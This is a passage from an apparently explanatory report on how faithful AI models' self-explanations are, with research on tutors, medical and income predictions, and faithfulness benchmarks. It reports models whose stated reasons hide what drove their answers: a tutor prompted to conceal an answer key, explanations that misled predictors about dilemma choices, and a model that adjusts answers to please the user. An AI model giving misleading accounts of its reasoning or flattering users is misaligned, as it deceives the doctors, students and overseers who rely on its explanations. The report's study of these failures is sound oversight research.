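Schools can also check whether scores depend on things that should not matter. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes such a test of one automated scoring system. Padding an answer with meaningless text made little difference to its score, and the sophistication of the writing had relatively little effect. Repeating text generally lowered the score, although it had raised scores in some older systems. Results like these make some hidden reasons for a score less likely, but they do not show that the reasons given to a particular student are the real ones.

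For a contested grade, the school could first have the model mark the unchanged essay several times. If the grade varies between a B and a C, chance may have decided the original grade, and no explanation based on the essay alone would be complete. If the grade is stable, a teacher could correct the weakness the explanation cites and have the model mark the essay again. A higher grade would support the explanation, but an unchanged grade would be harder to interpret, because another weakness might be enough to keep it low.

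### Tutoring systems

Tutoring systems explain both the subject they teach and their own decisions. An explanation of how to solve an equation can be correct and helpful even if the model didn't solve it that way. Faithfulness matters more when the system explains its own decisions, as in "I chose this exercise because you keep confusing area with perimeter."

Researchers do not seem to have tested the faithfulness of such explanations in any deployed tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models and recorded which of seven elements each study contained. Faithfulness was not one of the seven. About 88% of the studies evaluated teaching quality, and 39% measured a later outcome, such as performance on a task.

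A few studies come close to testing whether a model's stated reasons explain its output. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) removed information from prompts about 75 real tutoring situations and checked whether the models' advice changed. They tested three models, now old, with five kinds of information, including the student's mistakes and the hints already shown. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and information had a statistically significant effect, about what chance would produce. If a tutor using one of these models had said that its advice was based on the student's mistakes, there would have been good reason to doubt it. But Borchers and Shou tested only the advice, not any reasons given for it.

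Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*. They gave a small model 1,000 school mathematics problems and told it to explain each solution step by step. In one version, the prompt included a private answer key that gave the correct answer plus one. Accuracy fell from 78% to 61%, and 272 of the 387 wrong answers matched the key. In those cases the explanation looked like a derivation, but the key had probably determined the answer.

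This resembles a hint test, except that the prompt told the model to keep the answer key private and write as if it had worked out the answer from the problem. Leaving out the key therefore shows that the model followed instructions more than that it naturally tends to hide influences. Real tutoring products may contain similar instructions, because a tutor that reveals the answer key is less useful to students.

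Shen and colleagues also took explanations written with a correct key, kept only the first tenth of each, and asked the model for the answer. It was right 99.7% of the time with the key still in the prompt, but only 12.6% of the time without it. A tester who left the key in place could easily and mistakenly conclude that the opening lines of the explanation already contained the answer.

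## Whether an explanation helps predict what the model does next

Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations contain useful information about how a model decides, whereas most of the tests in medicine, law and education look for ways explanations fail. For all 18 models they tested, software that was given the model's explanation of its answer to one case was better at predicting its answer to a similar case. This is the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations, the reasons that models give for their own answers. But explanations written by other models helped almost as much, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from faithfulness.

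### How the prediction test works

Suppose a model predicts that a man in his forties does not have heart disease and explains that he is fairly young. If age really mattered, the model might give a different answer for an older man with the same symptoms. A reader of the explanation could anticipate that. Researchers call this property simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. The test has four steps:

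1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question. It guesses how the first model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in front of it.
4. The model under test answers the similar question, which shows whether each guess was right.

Mayne and colleagues compare the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

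normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 0.33, or a third of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions less accurate overall.

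The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three medical datasets cover heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. The other four cover employees leaving their jobs, incomes, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers. The researchers averaged the results across five predictor models.

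Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair come from the dataset and differ in at most two facts. Taking both from the dataset avoids the impossible patients that software can create when it edits one fact at a time. Keeping them similar avoids testing the predictor's knowledge of things the explanation doesn't cover. In an example from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation could be perfectly faithful and still not help, because the predictor would have to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

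Only five of the datasets contain real records, however. The employee data are synthetic, and software generated the dilemmas.

### The results

All 18 models' explanations improved the predictions, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors guessed wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain | Misled every predictor |
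|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest, at 36.5%. Extra reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all.

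The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations made the predictions worse on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. A hospital therefore could not assume that a model with a good overall score would give useful explanations on the hospital's own cases.

The explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped the predictors more than the models' public reasoning traces did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. This is encouraging for customers who cannot see a model's full trace. The prompt may have helped, because it told the models to discuss how each piece of information had influenced the decision and to list the most important factors. The short reasons given in an ordinary product might be less useful.

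### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the genders of the passengers and pedestrians, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

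Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the car to continue both times. But the researchers collected only one answer to each version, so either reversal could be due to chance. Asking each version 30 times would have shown whether gender caused the reversals.

In a case about incomes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white manager who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and did not mention race or marital status. Yet it made the opposite prediction about a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. Because race and marital status both changed, the comparison cannot show which one mattered, or whether it took the combination. Across the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race or sex.

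The rates in the last column of the table may overstate how often explanations mislead. They include every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, and the predictors would probably have got some of these wrong without it. Others will be due to chance, because the model's answers vary. The researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalised gain of only 78%. With the model's explanations, the gain was 36%, so chance accounts for some of the shortfall from 100% but not most of it.

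### Why the researchers did not use hints or reasoning errors

Mayne and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, which look for undisclosed hints or mistakes in reasoning, will stop working as models improve. A model that resists hints and makes few mistakes gives these tests little to measure, even if its explanations are unfaithful. They call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company stated that it had no viable evaluations dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

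A prediction test can be used even when the model does nothing wrong. An excellent diagnostic model should still change its answer when the relevant facts change, and a faithful explanation should help an observer predict when it will.

The argument is reasonable, although hints still gave a signal in 2025, when three leading commercial models followed most wrong hints on medical questions. Prediction tests may also lose some of their signal as predictors improve, because better predictors need less help from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the five predictors, was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, went from 65.0% to 76.9%. The formula gives a normalised gain of about 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and 34% for Qwen3-32B, so the normalisation does not fully correct for the predictor's ability.

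### Other models' explanations work almost as well

An explanation might help a predictor by pointing out what matters in the case, even if it doesn't reflect the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, such as GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude stressed that her salary was low for her age and education. The follow-up case was a woman who had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's follow-up answer correctly when they read that model's explanation, and were wrong when they read the other model's.

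On average, though, the difference was small:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points is statistically reliable in every model family. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But the other models' explanations produced a gain 88% to 95% as large. Some of that gain may still reflect faithfulness, because models that give the same answer often have similar reasons. The rest could come from information about the task that any competent explanation would contain.

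Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. The step-by-step reasoning that Llama 3 wrote before answering raised the accuracy of predictions about its answers to other questions by 24 points. The same reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about other models' answers by 18 points. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

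Explanations may also help by making predictors more cautious. When a model gave the same answer to both cases in a pair, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiment wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. If the models kept their answers in two-thirds of the pairs, this drop in errors alone would account for at least three-quarters of the gain in accuracy. Knowing that an answer is stable is useful, but almost any detailed justification might give that impression. A hospital that ran this test should report the results separately for pairs in which the answer changed, because those are the pairs that show what the decision depended on.

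### Predicting an answer without describing the process

A false explanation can also help predict what a model does if the stated reason tends to accompany the real one. For example, a model might diagnose diabetes from blood glucose while its explanation cites insulin. In real records the two often rise and fall together, so predictions based on the explanation would often be right. An artificial case with high glucose and normal insulin might be the quickest way to expose the false explanation, which is a drawback of testing with realistic cases.

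In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of small classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by occupation. A predictor could often guess the classifier's output by doing the task itself, so they replaced the occupation names with labels such as "Class_0". They then added a dummy explanation that revealed only which label meant "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

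Conversely, a faithful explanation will appear worthless if the predictor ignores it and solves the task itself. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases in which the tested model is wrong, because a predictor cannot anticipate its errors just by knowing the right answer.

### From an average to one patient

Explanations that are helpful on average can still mislead in individual cases. After reading GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors were still wrong about 18% of the time, and a doctor would not know which explanations were responsible. The models' stated confidence helps a little. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 12 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence, though models rarely reported low confidence. High confidence did not indicate that the model's answer was correct.

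The predictions were also about the model's diagnosis rather than the patient's actual condition. No model was right about more than 61% of the heart disease cases, so an explanation could help predict diagnoses that were wrong.

A more direct way than a prediction test to check a model's explanation about one patient is to change the facts it cites and ask the model again. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about their own prediction tests, since anyone who can query the model can run that experiment. Prediction tests are more useful for comparing models before buying one, and they also work on hosted models.

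The patient descriptions in these tests were also much simpler than real ones. One heart disease case was a single sentence that gave nine facts as categories such as "normal cholesterol", and the model had to answer yes or no. A discharge letter or an essay is longer and less orderly, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending the method to free text as an open problem.

Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit may not carry over. They studied surprising behaviour in response to ordinary requests, such as the programming error caused by the names "max" and "min". They asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, then had five other models predict whether particular edits would change it, and the explanations did not improve the predictions. The cases were selected for being unexpected, so they were probably harder to explain than a typical diagnosis. The researchers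 also found no sign that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When they trained two small models on the same examples of how one of them behaved, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did.

### What people gain from explanations

Software made the predictions in these experiments, but doctors and teachers have to read the explanations themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer variations on yes-or-no questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, that difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

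Two software judges gained far more in the same study, about 15 and 30 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the software could decline to guess, which probably lowered its accuracy without explanations. Still, the difference is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that helps software will help a person.

Some explanations led people away from a correct guess. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. If an explanation makes a doctor more confident but no more accurate, the doctor is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

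### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026), argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. One reason is that answers and explanations vary from run to run and with small changes in wording or punctuation. Another is that tests that delete part of a question assume that the model relied on the text and that each part of the text contributes separately. The model may instead answer from what it learned in training, or react to the edited text because it reads oddly.

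One proposal is to pay more attention to whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor would treat its output as arguments to evaluate, not as a report of how the model thinks. Researchers could then measure whether doctors who saw the arguments made fewer mistakes or noticed the model's errors sooner.

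This is a sensible way to design a tool for someone who can check the evidence and makes the final decision, but it is much less useful for an audit. A student contesting a mark, or a regulator looking for discrimination, needs to know what affected the decision, and good arguments for the result do not show that. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights also showed that better decisions do not prove an explanation is faithful.

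An auditor could also reply that these objections call for better tests. Repeated runs and comparisons with harmless rewordings deal with much of the variation. The objection to deletion is harder to answer, but if a model cites a symptom and would have given the same answer from memory without it, that is often a sign of an unfaithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this last point. They also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability should complement faithfulness, not replace it. They therefore disagree with auditors less than their criticism of the tests might suggest.

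### Training models to pass the test

Developers can also use prediction as a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make the cue's influence clear, and the researchers trained it on the new version.

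This worked well for planted cues. On a set of logic questions, the second model detected 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12% before training, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Training on general-knowledge questions also improved detection on medical exam questions. The trained models could still follow the cues, but they were more likely to say so. One model, asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, wrote that it would normally say yes but would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion.

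Prediction accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, when the second question was an ordinary variation on the first, with no cue. On legal questions, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers rather than better reasoning. The researchers saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. Training also didn't help much with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

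A developer could train a model to disclose the cues in a standard hint test and still know little about its explanations of ordinary cases. Training can even make explanations more misleading. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour using the results of thousands of experiments. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because many of their specific, confident claims about what would change the answer were wrong.

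## Whether the tests can detect an unfaithful explanation

Most papers that propose a faithfulness test do not report how often the test is wrong about an explanation. To measure this, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, and several groups have tried to build collections of them. Most of the usual tests did little better than guessing on these collections, although some of the worst scores come from how the researchers counted ties.

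### Two versions of a model that agree for different reasons

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so some try to plant a known one. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make two versions of a model, one given the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France and the other that London is. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

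The researchers run a faithfulness test on the first version with both explanations, and the test succeeds if the Berlin explanation gets the higher score. Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a test gets right:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

A test that gets 610 of 1,000 pairs right has a diagnosticity of 0.61, and random scores would give about 0.5. The two explanations in each pair come with the same answer and are equally absurd to a reader, so a test cannot succeed by picking the correct answer or the more plausible reason.

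There are four sets of questions:

- Fact-checking, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", for versions that have been given the false fact that she is a researcher or a lawyer.
- Analogies, such as Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what. One version gets the wrong capitals, so it has to rely on Paris being a city in France.
- Counting, such as how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. One version gets the false facts that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, so the answer is still two.
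- Questions that need several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The versions get different numbers of children for Genghis Khan.

In the main experiments, the edit was just a sentence in the prompt that stated a new fact and told the model to use it. Software wrote the explanations so that each one stated the edited fact.

### How seven tests did

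Zaman and Srivastava tried seven existing tests:

| Test | What it does | When an explanation counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the new word |
| Simulatability | Shows the explanation to another model | It helps that model predict the answer |
| Early answering | Cuts the explanation short | The answer changes |
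| Filler tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the explanation | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation | The answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | Uses Shapley values to find the input words that influenced the answer and the explanation | The two sets of influences are similar |

The next table shows each test's diagnosticity on two small models, first Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works on explanations written before or after the answer.

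| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
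| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

No test scored significantly above 0.5 on every set of questions. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight of its scores above 0.5, but only five significantly so. Even its best score meant getting almost four pairs in ten wrong.

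A test that works well on one model may not work on another. On fact-checking, a test that replaces the explanation with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models may react to cut or garbled text because it is unusual, whether or not the explanation was faithful.

The same two researchers later wrote *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which recommends, among other things, supplementing hint tests with tests that corrupt the reasoning. Their earlier results are a reason to be careful with that advice, because early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes are all tests of this kind.

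The test in the newborn case deleted a cited fact from the question. None of the seven tests does this, so the scores do not apply directly to the deletion tests on medical questions. It is still unknown how well those tests distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

### Why yes-or-no tests score near zero

A score of 0.00 mostly reflects ties. If a test gives only a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, both explanations in a pair often get the same verdict, and the pair counts as a failure. Choosing each verdict by coin toss would produce ties on half the pairs and a score of 0.25, so tests of this type should be compared with 0.25 rather than 0.5.

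To measure this effect, Zaman and Srivastava ran two versions of four of the tests on Qwen. One version checked whether the answer changed, and the other measured how much the answer's probability changed. On fact-checking, the filler-token test scored 0.008 with the answer version and 0.824 with the probability version, while the paraphrasing test scored 0.278 and 0.561. The probability version did better on all four sets of questions.

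A tester should record how much the answer's probability changes, not just whether the answer changes. Customers who can't see these probabilities in a hosted model can estimate them by asking the same question many times, as Matton and colleagues did.

Two of the tests probably could not have detected the unfaithful explanation in this experiment. The counterfactual edits test checks whether the explanation mentions a randomly inserted word. If software wrote both explanations in advance, neither would mention the word except by accident. The simulatability test checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer, but "Berlin is the capital" and "London is the capital" both point to "no". Mayne and colleagues use a prediction test that asks about a related question instead, which could distinguish the two explanations. Someone who read the Berlin explanation would expect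 the model to say "yes" when asked if Berlin is the capital of France, while someone who read the London explanation would not.

### Whether the edits took hold

The method depends on the planted fact being the model's real reason. If the model ignored the sentence about Berlin, an explanation citing Berlin would be unfaithful, but a test that detected this would get no credit.

Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. An explanation that fits the planted fact should have lower perplexity than one that does not. This was true of nearly every fact-checking pair but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had seen the real capitals so often in training. The analogy scores are therefore very hard to interpret, and they include the two highest in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.90 and 0.94 on Gemma.

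The perplexity check is fairly weak evidence even when it succeeds, because a prompt that mentions Berlin makes a sentence about Berlin less unexpected whether or not the model used the fact to answer. The researchers also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Scores were generally lower with MEMIT, though the tests that did well with one method tended to do well with the other.

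Tests may work better on larger models, but the evidence is mixed. On the counting questions, the paraphrasing score rose from 0.74 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.94 with a 72-billion-parameter one, while the filler-token score fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Both changes may have the same cause, because the paraphrasing score is higher when answers stay the same and the filler-token score is higher when they change. If a model's answer is simply less likely to change after an explanation that agrees with its prompt, the model will score high on paraphrasing and low on filler tokens, whether or not the answer depended on the explanation.

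### Traces labelled by experts

A more obvious approach is to have people read the reasoning. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The experts looked for visible signs of two problems: reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, and reasoning whose steps do not connect. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the total.

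The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. That is high, but they had first discussed their disagreements and thrown out the cases they could not settle.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and use visible signs as practical substitutes. This is a serious weakness, because Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, and Levy and colleagues' readers scored poorly. The experts would probably label a smooth trace faithful even if it were entirely invented, and a trace that skips a step can still report the rest of the reasoning accurately.

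The labels also overlap with whether the answer was right:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

A detector that called every wrong answer unfaithful, without examining the model's reasoning, would catch 52% of the unfaithful traces and pass 76% of the faithful ones, an average of 64%. Any detector that scores about 64% on these labels may therefore be detecting wrong answers rather than unfaithfulness.

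*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-analyses a set of human-labelled traces and concludes that metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness where the models are wrong. It also finds that the documentation's definitions of the four label codes did not match the data. The labels seem to have been sound, but anyone who relied on the documentation could have misread them when scoring a detector.

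### Tasks whose output reveals the steps

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoids human judgement by using tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. Suppose a model has to convert a dose using one of two tables that give different results. The final number shows which table the model used. If the reasoning trace names the other table, it is unfaithful, and software can label it automatically.

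The BonaFide benchmark has 3,066 labelled traces from 10 models on 13 tasks. It scores each test by AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC resembles diagnosticity, except that the two traces can come from different questions and a tie normally counts as half a success.

Most tests had an AUROC near 0.5, which is no better than chance, and did worse on longer traces. The best test for whole traces reached 0.70, and a different test was best for single steps, at 0.59. With an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold that caught about 64% of unfaithful traces would typically also flag about 36% of faithful ones. Neither test worked reliably across settings, and both were expensive to run.

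This is probably the best evidence so far that the usual tests are poor, because the labels do not depend on a reader's impression or on whether an edit took effect. However, the tasks have to be unusual, because a model could reach most diagnoses and essay marks in many different ways, and the output does not show which one it used.

Newer detectors do better by reading the model's internals. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tests one such detector on BonaFide and FaithCoT-Bench. The detector averaged 0.749 on a Qwen model and 0.737 on a Llama model, where guessing gives 0.5. The strongest existing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, about what flagging wrong answers would achieve on the expert labels. The improvement is substantial, but a detector at this level still misjudges many individual traces, and customers of hosted models cannot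 run it because they lack access to the internals.

### Explanations of a fully known environment

Sometimes a language model explains the decisions of another program, such as one that has learned to play a game. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether a model has the knowledge this requires. One of the paper's seven environments is a slippery four-by-four grid, where the player must reach a goal without sliding into a hole. A model checker, software that works through every possible state, calculates the exact probability of success after each move. The researchers then ask the language model which move is best or which of two squares is safer, and software marks the answers.

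A reasoning model passed 85% of these cases and a mid-sized model 70%. A model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. The researchers chose hard cases, so the first two models might do better on typical cases.

The right answers in this test are certain, but they are about the game, not the reasons for the program's moves. A model that cannot identify the safest move cannot reliably explain why the program made it, so Gross and Spieker describe passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations. It is not sufficient, because a model might correctly identify moving right as safest and give that as the reason, when the program would have moved right whether or not it was safest. The method also needs a complete formal description of the environment, which hardly any medical, legal or teaching decision has.

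### When two tests disagree

Without a reliable answer key, an organisation might run two tests and trust the explanations that pass both. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tests. One was the faithfulness half of LExT, the composite score from medicine. The other rewrites an explanation to support a different answer, then checks whether the model switches to that answer. On average, the two tests gave opposite results for about half of the explanations.

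The disagreement is striking because one of the three parts of LExT's faithfulness score works in nearly the same way as the second test. But part of it may come from the cut-off. LExT gives a numerical score, and Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the second test passed three-quarters of them, the verdicts would differ on at least half, even if both tests ranked the explanations in the same order. The direction of the disagreement was consistent within each dataset, which would fit a cut-off effect. Comparing the rankings would show how much the tests disagree apart from that effect.

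The choice of test still had large practical effects. The researchers used the explanations as worked examples in prompts, and compared the highest-scoring ones on each test with a random selection. On school mathematics problems, the examples chosen by LExT lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by 6 percentage points, and those chosen by the second test lowered it by 41. With a larger Llama model, both sets raised accuracy by at least 35 points. An organisation that filtered explanations by such scores would get quite different results depending on which test it used.

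### Training a model to pass one test

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, also look for a connection between tests. They use their framework, FaithMATE, to train a model to score higher on one test and then measure it on the others. If all the tests measured faithfulness, a model that improved on one should also improve on the rest.

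They used three small models and two sets of questions, one on science (OpenBookQA) and one on logic (LogiQA). Most of the tests were the text-based ones that Zaman and Srivastava had examined, such as paraphrasing and adding mistakes. Another type of test changes the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes.

| Trained to do better on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
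|---|---|---|
| A text-based test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text-based tests, science | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Text-based tests, logic | 23 of 25 |
| A text-based test | Other text-based tests, science | 45 of 72 |
| A text-based test | Other text-based tests, logic | 51 of 72 |

If training on one test had no effect on the others, about half the cases should improve by chance. The results for the unlearning test are well above that. Those between text-based tests are weaker, at 63% and 71%, which is odd given how similar the methods are. Some of these tests reward opposite behavior, since a model scores better on the paraphrasing test when its answer stays the same and on the adding-mistakes test when its answer changes.

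The improvements were also small. Training directly on the unlearning test raised its score by about 0.05 on the science questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Improvement on several tests also doesn't necessarily mean that explanations became more faithful. Sun and colleagues read the traces and found that gains shared by several text-based tests usually came from a better match between the reasoning and the final answer, which a model could achieve by writing tidier justifications.

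### Judge models that look for broken steps

Many organisations would rather have a judge model read the explanation than run an experiment. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well three judge models, all now old, find flaws in mathematical solutions. They took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model replace one step in each with a plausible one that did not follow from the steps before it. They showed the judges either the altered step and what came before it, or the whole solution. They also included the unaltered originals to count false alarms.

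| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: noticed the error | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| One step: false alarms | 11% | 30% | 10% |
| Whole solution: noticed an error | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Whole solution: false alarms | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| Whole solution: found the right step | 58% | 56% | 68% |

The judges did reasonably well on single steps. When they checked whole solutions, which is how most people would use them, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of correct solutions. One judge's 94% detection rate is much less meaningful because that judge also reported errors in two in five correct solutions.

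The judges were worse at detecting missing steps. When the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps, produced a reference score of 2.2, though this is not a perfect standard either. But all three judges scored completeness too high at every level of deletion, and their scores only weakly tracked which solutions had lost the most.

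Mittal and Arike call this faithfulness, but their definition describes logical coherence, because it asks whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether any essential step is missing. Their experiment doesn't examine how a model reached an answer, and it counts the unaltered solutions as faithful because people approved the mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's apparently unfaithful explanation of the newborn's diagnosis would probably pass this test. Conversely, a model might misread a blood result, reason badly from it and report all of this accurately. A good judge would fail that explanation for its logic even though it was faithful.

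A coherence check is still useful, because a doctor or a student should not have to rely on reasoning that makes no sense. But it does not test whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and these judges were not very good at assessing coherence.

### Looking for the stated reason inside the model

White-box tests try to avoid inferring a model's reasons from its answers. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, use questions that need two steps, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. A model that answers "Sweden" might explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. NeuroFaith has three steps:

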